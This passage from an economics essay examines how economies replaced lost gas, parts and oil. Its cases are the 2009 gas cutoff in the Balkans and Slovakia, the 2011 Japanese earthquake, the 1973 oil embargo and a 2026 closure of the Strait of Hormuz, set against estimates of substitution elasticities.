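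Serbia's government ordered every gas user that could switch to another fuel to do so (Government of Serbia, *Government prescribes measures to protect Serbia's energy system*). Parts of Novi Sad with about 100,000 residents lost their heating on the night of 7 January because the plants serving them had no alternative to gas (Serbian Armed Forces, *SAF and MOD Help Novi Sad*). Across the Balkans, hundreds of thousands of households lost heat at first (The Moscow Times, *Gas Woes Threaten Economies*).

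Electricity replaced some of the missing gas. Serbia and Bosnia used record amounts that January, especially before the heating plants had switched to oil, and Silla called it a "good surprise" that the power systems coped. They coped partly because the region generated little of its electricity from gas, less than 6 percent in Bulgaria's case. Slovakia generated a larger share from gas, and the cutoff severely strained its power system. Households could switch from radiators to electric heaters overnight only because the electricity supply depended little on the missing gas.

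Factories had fewer options, and most of Bulgaria's gas-using industry shut down. On 6 January the economy minister ordered restrictions on gas use, but the order took two days to take effect. Silve and Noël think a quicker and better organised response could have saved enough gas to heat homes for a few days.

Slovakia stopped much of its industry even though it had enough gas in storage for several weeks. From 6 January, businesses with contracts for more than 60,000 cubic metres a year had to cut their use to the minimum that was technically safe. *Gas flows again, as the cost is counted* (Balogová, 2009) reports that US Steel reduced gas use at its Košice works on 7 January and that the carmaker Kia stopped its factory near Žilina the next day. Kia restarted the factory on 19 January, after losing production of 4,500 cars. Volkswagen was running again by 12 January.

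Whether Slovakia had to restrict industry this severely depends on how fast it could take gas out of storage. According to the Gas Coordination Group's list, storage could meet 76 percent of demand, which would have left some users without gas. The Commission later put the figure at 97 percent, which would have meant almost no shortage for a few weeks. But the Slovak government did not know that the cutoff would last only two weeks. If the government had let factories run normally and the dispute had continued into February, households might have run out of gas. A buffer therefore protects less output when nobody knows how long it has to last, because people save it from the first day.

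### What replaced the gas

Companies could sign contracts much faster than they could move gas in a new direction. According to Schülke, they found extra gas and arranged unusual routes for it within 24 to 48 hours. Serbia benefited because its pipeline already ran from Hungary. The list of 9 January shows Serbia recovering 12 percent through a new arrangement with Hungary. Gas from Hungarian storage eventually covered about half of Serbian consumption, which was enough for households and industry's basic needs.

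The Commission notes that even where connections existed, emergency measures took almost as long to arrange as the cutoff lasted. Engineers reversed the main pipeline between the Czech Republic and Slovakia on 18 January, and Slovakia lifted its restrictions on the 19th, one day before Russian gas returned. Greece began supplying Bulgaria at about the same time, without reversing the pipeline between them. Greek companies pumped gas from their LNG terminal into the southern end, which let Bulgaria take out gas that was already in the pipe. This provided 2.5 million cubic metres a day, a little over a third of what Bulgaria was missing.

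Larger and better connected countries did well. Norway's gas production reached a record on 6 January. Gazprom sent more gas through Belarus and Turkey, which made up for about 12 percent of the cut. Greece imported more LNG, and Austria, Germany and Italy needed no emergency intervention. None of this helped Bulgaria until the last days because the gas could not get there.

Prices did little to reduce demand in the worst affected countries. The Commission found that they hardly moved in eastern member states, so users with alternatives had no price incentive to leave the gas for others. Governments and gas companies decided who went without, similar to the rationing that Krebs expected in Germany.

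Much of the lack of substitutes came from a lack of preparation. Finland depended on Russian gas even more than Bulgaria did, but Silve and Noël consider Finland much more secure because most of its gas users could switch to oil. Bulgaria had lost its supply for about a day in January 2006 and had done little in response.

After the 2009 crisis, Silve and Noël compared ways for Bulgaria to protect itself. They divided each measure's total cost over 20 years by the peak daily gas use it would replace with other gas or switch to another fuel. The cheapest measures were making sure heating plants could actually burn oil and allowing gas to flow from LNG terminals in Greece and Turkey. Both cost much less per unit of protection than the government's preferred projects, a larger storage site and a new pipeline from Greece. Bulgaria could therefore have bought a good deal of short-run substitution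 cheaply, but only before the gas stopped.

### The cost of two weeks without gas

Estimates of the damage to Slovakia vary widely. Finance minister Ján Počiatek first estimated it at 1 to 1.5 percent of the year's GDP, according to The Slovak Spectator (2009). Marek Radvanský of the Slovak Academy of Sciences put it at 0.6 to 0.7 percent, or €430 to €500 million. Economists at Slovak banks expected less. One thought the cutoff might lower first-quarter growth by half a percentage point at most, and probably by half that, which would be well under 0.2 percent of annual GDP. Another expected companies to make up most of the lost production by the end of March.

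Radvanský's estimate works out to a loss of €33 to €38 million a day. By his figures, the Slovak economy normally produced about €195 million a day, so it would have lost between a sixth and a fifth of its output while the gas was off. He expected the daily loss to rise to about €103 million, more than half of normal output, if the cutoff lasted longer.

These daily figures are a better guide than the annual ones to how well Slovakia could substitute. An economy that stopped completely for two weeks would lose only about 4 percent of a year's output, and less if it caught up afterwards, so a small annual loss from a short cutoff is weak evidence that people found replacements.

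Catching up was unusually easy in 2009 because of the global recession. Kia had planned to shorten its working week to 30 hours because it lacked orders, but set it at 35 instead to build some of the missing cars. Many other Slovak companies had not been working at full capacity before the cutoff. Silla suggested that some firms in south-east Europe may have gained from a pause, since demand was weak and gas was about to become cheaper.

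The recession also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the gas cutoff. Slovak industrial production was more than a quarter lower in January 2009 than a year earlier (Liptáková 2009, *Production declines*), but analysts blamed the recession and bad weather as well as the cutoff. In Bulgaria, economy minister Petar Dimitrov said that at least 250 large companies had reported direct losses of 170 million levs ($113 million) by the end of the cutoff. That figure leaves out losses to their customers and suppliers, as well as the harm to people in unheated homes, who could not make up for a cold week later the way Kia could make up for lost production. Companies hoping for compensation also had a reason to report high losses.

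### American factories without Japanese parts

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 struck north-eastern Japan and caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Factories in the region made parts for cars and electronics, and some of their customers had no other source.

Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used the 2011 earthquake to measure how easily firms can replace an input within a few months. They studied the American affiliates of Japanese companies, which relied heavily on inputs from Japan, often from their own parent company. The earthquake had not damaged the affiliates' buildings or machines, so if their production fell more than that of similar American firms, missing parts were the likely reason.

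To find out, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar measured each firm's monthly imports by combining US customs records with data on company ownership. There were no monthly figures for each firm's production, so they used its exports to Canada and Mexico instead, assuming these rose and fell with production.

The affiliates' imports from Japan dropped sharply and took months to recover. Their output fell by about the same percentage as their imports, as expected under Leontief production. The study estimated an elasticity of about 0.2 between Japanese inputs and materials from elsewhere, and about 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's own workers and machines. A car plant without transmissions cannot make up for the shortage by hiring more people, and it can rarely find another company to make the same transmission within a few months.

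These are among the best estimates of substitution over months, but exports are an imperfect measure of output. A firm short of parts might supply its American customers first and cut exports by more than production, which would make the loss look too large. The affiliates had also built their factories around their parent companies' parts. American firms that imported from Japan but had no Japanese parent appeared somewhat better able to replace missing inputs.

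### How the losses spread within Japan

Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects of the same disaster through the Japanese economy. Using records of which firms bought from which others, they identified firms outside the disaster area that traded with firms inside it, and compared their sales with those of outside firms that did not.

Firms with a supplier in the disaster area grew 3 to 4 percentage points less over the following year than comparable firms. Those with a customer there grew about 3 points less, because the customer stopped ordering. Firms that traded with these firms, but not directly with the area, were also affected, though less. This is clear evidence of cascading effects, which hardly appeared in German industry in 2022.

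Using a model of the whole network of firms, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth in the following year by only 0.47 percentage points. The four worst affected prefectures had produced less than 5 percent of the country's output, so the loss equals about a tenth of their annual output. Losses can multiply several times along supply chains, as Krebs assumed for Germany, and still be small for the country if the initial damage covers only a small part of it.

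### Nexperia's chips in 2025

Carmakers went through a similar shortage in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September the Dutch government intervened in the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finish most of its chips. The chips are simple and cheap, and other companies make similar ones, but carmakers have to test and approve a new part before they install it, which usually takes months.

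Stocks kept Honda's car factory in Celaya, Mexico, running for a little over three weeks after the ban. Honda stopped the factory on 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began to exempt chips for civilian use in early November, and Honda's plants returned to normal production later that month, more because deliveries resumed than because of any replacement chips.

### Why Germany lost so little by comparison

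An elasticity of 0.03 for individual firms can be consistent with a mild first year in Germany, partly because a whole economy differs from a single plant and partly because of four features of the shocks.

The first is their length. German gas users had been adapting for almost a year when Nord Stream 1 stopped, while the American affiliates had only the few weeks that parts spend at sea. Research on tariffs suggests that the extra time matters. In *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) found that a 1 percent rise in the tariff-inclusive price reduced imports by about 0.8 percent in the first year and about 2 percent in the long run. These figures describe price changes rather than sudden stops, so they don't show how quickly an affiliate could have replaced its Japanese parts. But they do show that buyers keep finding new suppliers for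 years.

The inputs also differed in how specific they were. Gas and ammonia are much the same whoever supplies them, while a transmission fits only certain cars. Inoue and Todo (2024), in *Disruption Risk Evaluation on a Large-scale Production Network with Establishments and Products*, show how much this can matter by simulating about 184,000 Japanese factories. They repeatedly shut one factory at random and let the stoppage spread to its customers. In the simulation, a customer cannot replace one kind of input with another, but it is less likely to stop if it has a second supplier of the same input.

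The result depends on which inputs are counted as the same kind. When Inoue and Todo sorted inputs into about 2,400 products, stoppages spread further than when they sorted them into several hundred industries, because fewer suppliers could stand in for one another. The simulation has no stocks and its factories never restart, so it can't be used to estimate how large the losses in 2011 should have been. But its results suggest that shortages of a single product may not show up in models that divide an economy into broad sectors, like the 30 in "What if?". Missing such shortages matters less for gas and ammonia than it would for chips.

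Stocks also made a difference. Germany still had much of its stored gas in spring. Honda's stocks and those of its suppliers lasted about three weeks. Serbia had less than a day's worth of gas, and people in Novi Sad were cold on the first night after deliveries stopped.

Finally, other producers can sometimes fill the gap. An American who could not get a new Toyota in the summer of 2011 could buy a Ford, so the affiliates' losses may have been partly their competitors' gains. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar could not measure this, because they compared the affiliates with other firms and not with what the whole industry would have produced. Bulgaria had no such alternative for heating. Everyone on Sofia's district heating network lost the same supply at once, and companies with gas to sell could not deliver it until the cutoff was nearly over.

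## The 1973 oil embargo and the decade of adjustment that followed

In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and several other countries and cut their total output. World supply fell by only slightly more than 6 percent, but the price of oil roughly quadrupled and most rich countries went into recession. Oil then stayed expensive for over ten years, so the shock shows how the same users adjusted over a few months and over a decade. The cutoffs of 2009 and 2011 were too short to show both.

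### The embargo and the production cuts

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. On 17 October, the Arab members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, announced an embargo on countries they saw as supporting Israel. They then cut production, which reduced the supply of oil for all buyers, including countries not under the embargo.

The embargo mattered less because oil travels by ship and buyers can use oil from many places. International oil companies supplied the Netherlands, one of the embargo's targets, with oil from Iran, Nigeria and other countries outside the embargo, and sent Arab oil to the customers who would otherwise have bought that oil. The Dutch government banned Sunday driving in November 1973 and rationed petrol in January 1974, but ended rationing after a few weeks because enough oil was arriving. Importers shared the shortage fairly evenly, whether or not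 the embargo targeted them.

The United States imported 36 percent of its oil in 1973. Marketplace's *How an oil shortage in the 1970s shaped today’s economic policy* (2016) reports that tankers already on their way from the Middle East still arrived, which gave American buyers a short buffer. The White House expected to lose 10 to 17 percent of the country's petrol.

Rerouting could not make up for the production cuts. Hamilton (2010), in *Historical Oil Shocks*, estimates that Arab output in November was 4.4 million barrels a day below its September level, a drop equal to 7.5 percent of world production. Other producers, including Iran, made up a small part of this at first. Over the six months after September, the net shortfall averaged 2.3 million barrels a day, about 4 percent of world production. Kilian, Plante and Richter (2026), in *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means*,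 estimate that the world lost a little more than 6 percent of its supply for three quarters of a year. The closure of the strait in 2026 threatened about three times as much.

On 1 January 1974 the Persian Gulf producers doubled their oil price to almost $12 a barrel. It had been about $3 before the October 1973 war. The Iranian revolution and the Iran–Iraq war pushed it up again from 1979. Spending on oil rose from about 1.5 percent of world GDP before the first shock to about 7 percent by the end of the decade.

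The approximate formula from the German debate multiplies the cut by the average of the old and new spending shares. Even if the new share is set at 7 percent, which oil reached only after the second shock, losing 6 percent of the world's oil would have reduced world GDP by about a quarter of a percent, so something else must explain most of the recession.

### The first year

People used only slightly less oil at first. American motorists paid over a third more for petrol in 1974 than in 1973 and bought about 2 percent less. Total American oil use fell by about 4 percent. Hamilton told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that even very large price increases have usually caused little immediate change in oil use. The corrected price elasticity estimates for petrol in the first section, −0.09 in the short run and −0.31 in the long run, fit that description.

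The petrol queues that Americans remember were partly caused by government price controls. President Nixon had introduced the controls in 1971, and by June 1973, four months before the embargo, more than 1,000 filling stations had closed for lack of petrol. Resources' *Forty Years Later* argues that the controls worsened the shortage because American producers could not sell their oil at the high price of imported oil, and so had less reason to produce more.

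Hamilton cites estimates by H. E. Frech and William Lee that waiting in queues added 12 percent to the cost of petrol for city drivers in December 1973 and 50 percent in March 1974. For rural drivers, it added 24 and 84 percent. Nobody earned anything from the hours drivers spent in line, whereas a higher pump price would have discouraged driving just as well and paid suppliers to provide more petrol.

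American GDP fell by 2.5 percent between the first quarter of 1974 and the first quarter of 1975. West Germany banned driving on four Sundays in late 1973. Its economy grew by almost 5 percent that year and about 1 percent in 1974, then shrank by about 1 percent in 1975.

### Hamilton's explanation

The missing oil was worth far too little to account for these losses. Hamilton calculates that the oil the world went without in those six months was worth $5.1 billion at $12 a barrel. That is about $10 billion at an annual rate, while American GDP alone fell by about $38 billion a year. If the lack of oil had been stopping firms from producing, they would have bid much more for it.

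In his slides *The Macroeconomic Effects of Oil Price Shocks*, Hamilton looks at what drivers stopped buying. If households spend 5 percent of their budget on energy, its price rises by 20 percent and they use as much as before, they have to cut their saving or other spending by 1 percent of their budget. Between September 1973 and July 1974, American consumers' spending on energy rose by $14.4 billion a year. That is less than half of the lost output, so Hamilton adds a further step to his explanation.

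Households cut back most on cars, especially the large ones that American companies made. The specialised workers and factories that made them stood idle, as Hamilton recalled in the German debate, and the lost income could exceed what drivers had originally saved. This was still a substitution problem, but it required finding new work for car workers rather than a replacement for oil.

Falling car production directly explains more of the American recession after mid-1979 than of the one after the embargo. Lower output of motor vehicles and parts took half a percentage point off GDP in the year to early 1975, a fifth of the total decline. In the year after the second quarter of 1979 it took off 0.8 points, while GDP fell by only 0.4 percent, so the economy would have grown if car production had held steady. These figures leave out the drop in spending by laid-off car workers.

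### Inflation and monetary policy

Barsky and Kilian (2004), in *Oil and the Macroeconomy Since the 1970s*, doubt that oil caused most of the economic damage. The Federal Reserve began tightening monetary policy eight months before the oil shock. The decade's largest monthly jump in consumer prices came in August 1973, before the war. American car sales had peaked almost a year before the war, and their later decline was gradual and small by historical standards.

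Barsky and Kilian also question whether the embargo arose from politics alone, as it appears to have done. They suggest that strong demand would have raised oil prices anyway, and that long-term arrangements in the oil market had delayed the rise. Prices had already been rising for many goods that no Arab government controlled. By Hamilton's figures, American producer prices rose by 42 percent for lumber and 96 percent for basic foods and animal feed between August 1971 and August 1973, but by only 10 percent for crude oil. The producers quietly dropped the embargo in 1974 once they had their higher price, without achieving its political aims.

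Hamilton accepts that economic conditions mattered but asks why, if they were the only cause, Iran raised production while its Arab neighbours cut theirs. He also notes that the most militant Arab governments led the embargo, including some that had no oil to sell. This is good evidence that politics determined the timing and size of the cuts, but it doesn't show that the cuts caused the recession.

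Barsky and Kilian also object to Hamilton's account of idle car workers. If output falls because workers have to move between industries, a fall in the oil price should also cause unemployment, because it shifts demand too. But when oil prices collapsed in 1986, American unemployment did not rise. Hamilton's partial answer is that the oil-producing states did have a regional recession in the mid-1980s.

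The timing supports Barsky and Kilian's account of how the recession began. Economists date its start to November 1973, when tankers that had sailed before the embargo were still arriving. Oil may well have deepened the recession in 1974. Barsky and Kilian use total car sales, which can hide a shift from large American cars to small imported ones, and Hamilton (2009), in *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08*, found significant effects on purchases of domestic cars in several oil shocks. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of oil from those of monetary tightening. In West Germany, too, the central bank had tightened sharply in the spring of 1973.

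The dispute has limited bearing on substitution because both sides agree that firms' loss of oil as an input caused only a small part of the damage. Barsky and Kilian cite Douglas Bohi's finding that energy-intensive industries did not lose more output or jobs than others after the 1970s shocks. In Germany in 2022, by contrast, production tended to fall most in the industries that used the most gas.

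### What changed by 1985

Adjustment continued long after the queues ended. Bousso (2026), in *Is Hindsight 20/20?*, lists the main changes: American drivers moved to smaller Japanese cars, European carmakers promoted diesel engines, and heavy industry replaced fuel oil with coal and gas. Western countries also developed new offshore oil fields, which added supply rather than substituting for oil. The table shows roughly how far some of these changes had gone after twelve years.

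| | 1973 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy of new American cars, miles per gallon | 14 | 27 |
| Fuel economy of all American cars on the road, miles per gallon | 13 | 17.5 |
| Oil's share of American electricity | 17% | 4% |
| Nuclear power's share of French electricity | 8% | 65% |
| Oil's share of Japan's energy | 77% | 56% |

The first two rows show why this took so long. In 1975 Congress required carmakers to roughly double the fuel economy of new cars by 1985, and they nearly did. But Americans kept driving their old cars until they wore out, so the average car on the road improved by only about a third.

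Power stations were slow to move away from oil, but then did so quickly. American utilities burned more oil in 1978 than in 1973, partly because natural gas was also scarce. After the second price rise, they cut their oil use by more than two thirds in seven years as coal and nuclear plants took over. France decided on a large nuclear programme in March 1974, within months of the embargo, but the first reactors ordered under it didn't begin supplying electricity until 1980.

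Japanese industry switched fuels in some sectors and turned to imports in others. Cement makers converted their kilns from oil to coal, mostly after 1979. Aluminium smelters, which ran on electricity generated from oil, made over a million tonnes in 1974. Almost all of them had closed by the late 1980s, and Japan imported the metal instead. BASF also replaced its own production with imports when it began buying ammonia abroad in 2022, but the switch took only months because the foreign plants already existed.

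World oil consumption fell substantially in the early 1980s. Saudi Arabia shut down three quarters of its production between 1981 and 1985 to support the price, which still fell by a quarter. When the Saudis gave up, the price collapsed from $27 a barrel in 1985 to $12 in 1986. Consumers had barely responded in 1974, but by the mid-1980s their lower demand and new production outside OPEC had left the cartel unable to support the price. Consumers had had more time to adjust, but they were also responding to another large price increase from the second shock.

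### Energy-saving innovation

*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to reconcile the two responses. It models the American economy as combining fossil fuel with labour and capital, and allows fuel-saving technology to improve separately from technology that saves labour and capital. The aim is to determine how much of any fall in fuel use comes from immediate substitution and how much from better technology.

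The team's earlier working paper, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), explains the method. It uses annual American data from 1949 to 2009 on output, labour, capital, and the use and price of oil, coal and gas combined. It leaves out fuel for private cars, because GDP does not count the trips people drive themselves. If firms pay for fuel according to what it adds to output, the level of energy-saving technology follows from the formula

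A = (Y/E) · h^(s/(s−1))

Here Y is output, E is fuel use, h is fuel's share of income and s is the elasticity of substitution. The formula gives a different history of technology for each value of s. Hassler and colleagues look for the value that makes technology change most smoothly, because engineers do not forget how to save fuel from one year to the next.

Suppose an oil shock doubles fuel's share of income in a year while fuel use per unit of output stays the same. If the elasticity s is 0.8, the exponent is −4, which implies that energy-saving technology got 94 percent worse. Firms that could substitute that easily would have cut their fuel use sharply when the price rose, so the formula can account for their unchanged use only through a collapse in technology. At s = 0.02, technology gets only about 1.4 percent worse. Over the whole period, an elasticity of 0.8 implies that technology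 improved more than 500-fold between 1980 and 1998 and then lost much of the gain.

The history is plausible only if the elasticity is below about 0.05. The 2012 paper's estimate is 0.0044, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), the companion paper to the 2021 article, gives the newer estimate as 0.02. These estimates imply that, within a year, American firms used fuel in almost fixed proportion to their other inputs.

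But the proportion changed. In the 2012 paper, energy-saving technology improved by 0.15 percent a year from 1949 to 1973, while fuel was getting cheaper. From 1973 to 1981 it improved by 3.69 percent a year. The pace dropped to 1.8 percent when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and rose to 2.35 percent when they recovered.

Hassler and colleagues explain this with a model in which a fixed number of researchers can work either on saving fuel or on making labour and capital more productive. When fuel becomes scarce and expensive, more of them work on saving it. In the long run, fuel's share of income settles at a level that depends only on how much other progress the economy gives up for each improvement in fuel saving. An elasticity of substitution of 1 would also keep the share stable, so an economy that can substitute almost nothing for fuel in any single year behaves over decades as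 if it could substitute much more.

Researchers who work on saving fuel are not available for other work. In the 2012 paper, each extra percentage point of growth in energy-saving technology was associated with about 0.8 points less growth in the technology for labour and capital. Fuel saving sped up as American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s. Barsky and Kilian, however, cite work by Mancur Olson concluding that energy was too small a part of the economy to explain the slowdown.

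These results require caution because the method counts every lasting fall in fuel use per unit of output as technology, including the fall that occurs when a country closes its smelters and imports metal. The method also adds the three fossil fuels together, so it misses a power station's switch from oil to coal, which was one of the main ways people replaced oil.

The second point also helps reconcile the estimate with the German evidence. With an elasticity of 0.02, the formula in the first section implies that a 20 percent cut in an input with a 1 percent share reduces output by about 12 percent, far more than Germany lost in 2022. But German firms that lacked gas could burn oil, while an economy short of all fossil fuels has fewer substitutes.

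The forecasts are less certain than the history. The 2012 paper predicted that if oil were the only source of energy, it would eventually take about half of national income. In the 2019 version, *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, fossil energy's predicted long-run share was a little below 10 percent, compared with 100 percent if nobody directed innovation towards saving it. In every version, innovation makes the economy much more flexible in the long run, but the versions differ on how dependent on energy it remains.

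### Rigid in one year and flexible over ten

The pace of improvement after 1973 shows how both descriptions can be true. At 3.69 percent a year, an economy needs about 3.6 percent less fuel for the same output after one year and about 30 percent less after ten. The response is therefore very small after twelve months, even if prices have quadrupled, but large after a decade because small annual savings accumulate.

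If drivers replace a tenth of their cars each year with cars that burn half as much petrol, total petrol use is 5 percent lower after one year and 50 percent lower after ten. The new cars are available from the start, but the rate of replacement limits the saving.

The speed of a loss matters as much as its size. An economy that loses 30 percent of its fuel gradually over ten years can keep producing throughout, though it must pay for the research and investment needed to adjust. If it loses the same 30 percent overnight, while it still uses fuel in nearly fixed proportions to other inputs, it loses close to 30 percent of its output until supply returns or technology catches up. Ten years of successful adjustment is therefore not evidence that the economy could have coped with the same loss all at once.

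In 1973 the sudden loss of oil was only 4 to 6 percent, and the deep reductions came later, as new cars and power stations replaced old ones. The embargo therefore doesn't show how a modern economy responds when it loses a large part of its oil in a month.

### Why oil did more damage than gas

Germany's economy stagnated after losing Russian gas, while the oil shock came with a severe recession, even though it involved a much smaller cut.

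| | Oil from 1973 | Gas in Germany from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply lost | About 6% of world supply | 41% of normal use, or 20% after extra imports |
| Share of spending | 1.5% of world GDP, rising to 7% by the end of the decade | 1% of national expenditure, rising to about 4% |
| Manufacturing's share of German output | Over a third | About a fifth |
| When households paid more | At the next visit to a filling station | Often months later, because of long contracts and annual bills |
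| Worst fall in output | 2.5% over a year in the United States | 0.4% in one quarter |

Because oil made up a larger share of spending, a given percentage increase in its price took more from household budgets. This effect explains the decade as a whole better than it explains 1974. Olson estimated the extra cost of imported oil at about 1 percent of GDP a year from 1974 to 1978, and 2 to 3 percent from 1979 to 1981. Germany's bill for all its energy imports rose by about 2 percent of national income in 2022, more than Olson's annual estimate for the first oil shock.

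The speed and form of the price increase probably mattered more in the first year. Motorists faced the new price immediately and cut their other spending. German households had months before their bills rose, and by then the government had promised to pay part of them. The households could also turn down the heating.

In the 1970s, more people than in 2022 worked in factories that were hard to convert when demand shifted. West Germany was more industrial than Germany was in 2022, and the car industry was one of the largest employers in the United States.

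Policy also made a difference. American price controls left drivers queuing, while Germany let wholesale gas prices rise and paid households a credit that rewarded them for using less gas. Both shocks came during high inflation, but if Barsky and Kilian are right, much of the American recession resulted from monetary tightening and would have happened even if the oil had kept flowing. The loss of oil would then have done less economic damage than the recession suggests, and the gap between the two shocks would be smaller than it looks in the table.

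## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and within days almost no tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil had passed through the strait. The loss was far more sudden than Germany's loss of Russian gas, and importers everywhere faced it at once. Yet oil stayed well below the $200 a barrel some had predicted, and the world economy kept growing. Economists disagree about how much of this was due to users adapting and how much to stocks temporarily covering the shortage.

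### From closure to partial reopening

Before the war, about 20 million barrels a day (mb/d) of crude oil and refined products passed through the strait. Flows averaged 2.7 mb/d from March through May, according to *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates importing countries' emergency oil stocks.

A ceasefire on 7 April did not reopen the strait. On 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports, which threatened the oil that Iran was still exporting. On 17 June the US and Iran signed a memorandum that ended the blockade, reopened the strait and began 60 days of talks (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026).

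Exports rose, but traffic did not return to normal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* lists obstacles including sea mines, damaged oil facilities and the prospect of Iranian transit fees. Iran had promised free passage for only 60 days, and it attacked ships that ignored its procedures. On 8 July, after more of these attacks and American strikes in response, President Trump declared the agreement over. The blockade resumed the following week.

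Reports from late summer describe the strait as closed again. Gnana (2026), in *Strait of Hormuz traffic drops to seven ships*, counted seven vessels on 11 August, and Stephen (2026), in *Oil crisis deepens*, counted four in mid-September. These counts probably missed many tankers because crews were switching off their location signals to avoid attack.

Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026) describes how this had become a regular system by autumn. Tankers cross at night through a lane near Oman that American forces protect, transfer their oil to ships waiting outside, and go back for more. The Gulf's crude exports almost recovered in October. In November they averaged about 13 mb/d, or about 80 percent of the pre-war level, with two thirds going through the strait and one third through pipelines that bypass it. Iran has responded with more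 attacks, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began.

### What forecasters expected

Kilian and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas modelled a closure that removed close to 20 percent of the world's oil supply from the second quarter of 2026. They expected the American benchmark price, West Texas Intermediate, to rise from $60 to $98 in that quarter. They also expected annualized world growth to be 2.9 percentage points lower, leaving output in the quarter about 0.7 percent lower than without the closure. The later effects depended on how long the closure lasted.

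| Length of closure | Highest quarterly oil price | Effect on world growth over 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $98 | −0.2 points |
| Two quarters | $115 | −0.3 points |
| Three quarters | $132 | −1.3 points |

In this forecast, the price keeps rising although the amount of missing oil stays the same. By the Le Chatelier principle, the price should fall as users get more time to adapt. It probably rises because traders in the model also draw down stocks, which shrink as the closure continues. If consumers alone absorbed a 20 percent cut, a price increase from $60 to $98 would imply a price elasticity of at least 0.3 in magnitude. That is about the corrected long-run estimate for petrol, so the forecast for the first quarter seems to rely heavily on stocks.

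Other forecasters expected higher prices. In March the consultancy Capital Economics said oil could reach $150 if the war lasted three months and did lasting damage to Iran's main oil terminal, according to The Irish Times' *The economic consequences of US-Israeli war with Iran* (2026). The economist Brooks (2026) writes in *Requiem for $200 Oil* that many commentators called $200 imminent.

Tankers that had left the Gulf before the war were still arriving in Asia and Europe, and traders kept hoping for peace. Paul Krugman argued in *The Oil Crisis is About to Get Physical* that once these deliveries ended, hope could no longer hold down the price of oil, which would have to rise sharply until enough buyers gave up.

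The price rise needed to reduce demand depends on the elasticity. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, put the short-run price elasticity of oil at around −0.03, while Brooks used −0.15, the middle of the academic estimates. The table shows the prices at which users would cut back by 5 or 10 percent. It starts from $70 a barrel, roughly the pre-war price of Brent, the international benchmark, and assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the price climbs.

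| Price elasticity | Price if use must fall by 5% | Price if use must fall by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | $99 | $141 |
| −0.10 | $117 | $201 |
| −0.05 | $195 | $576 |
| −0.03 | $387 | Over $2,300 |

A price of $200 did not require extreme assumptions. An elasticity of −0.10 and a 10 percent cut would have been enough, as would an elasticity of −0.05 and a 5 percent cut. The elasticity of −0.03 in the last row is hard to believe for a 10 percent cut, because people would find other ways to save oil long before it cost thousands of dollars a barrel. But it may be realistic for small cuts over a few weeks.

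Brooks estimated in March that losing 10 mb/d, about a tenth of world supply, would raise the price by 70 to 80 percent, to at most about $125. The $141 in the table is higher mainly because, with a constant elasticity, each further cut raises the price by more than the one before.

### Prices, consumption and growth

Brent futures, which are contracts for later delivery, peaked at $126 a barrel. Buyers who needed oil immediately paid more, with North Sea cargoes for prompt delivery reaching a record $144 in early April, more than double the pre-war price. Diesel and jet fuel prices rose even faster.

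Crude then became much cheaper. In July, after the memorandum had collapsed, Brent cost about $85 (Al-Monitor, *Oil prices climb to $85 as US-Iran attacks intensify, Hormuz traffic stalls*, 2026). The price rose again in the autumn. *Oil's Fragile Lifeline* (Barber, 2026) reports that Brent fell about 17 percent in one week to $98.32 on 6 November, so it must have cost around $118 at the end of October. On 2 December it cost $96.30 (Ship & Bunker, *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact*, 2026).

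Oil consumption fell by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter compared with a year earlier and by 3.8 million in the third, according to IEA figures from November cited in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The IEA expects a fall of 2.7 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter.

Forecasters underestimated this response. Before the war, the IEA expected consumption to grow by 0.85 mb/d in 2026. In the spring it predicted a decline of 0.42 mb/d for the year and 2.4 mb/d for the second quarter, according to Energy Connects' *IEA*. The actual second-quarter fall was more than twice as large. By November the predicted decline for the year had grown to 2.7 mb/d.

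In July the International Monetary Fund still forecast world growth of 3 percent for 2026, only modestly less than before. The forecast could prove wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic case in the Dallas study.

The Dallas forecast assumed a much larger loss than the one that occurred. From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 mb/d less than a year earlier, a drop of less than 8 percent. Kilian and colleagues calculated that a 10 percent loss would lower second-quarter growth by 1.6 points instead of 2.9. The 1.6-point figure is fairer to compare with the outcome, and the modest IMF revision does not contradict it.

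### How long the buffers could last

In May, when the strait was still closed, Brookings' *The timing of the impending crude crisis* (2026) examined why crude had not become more expensive. It left out refined products and divided the ways of replacing lost crude into those that could continue indefinitely and those that would run out.

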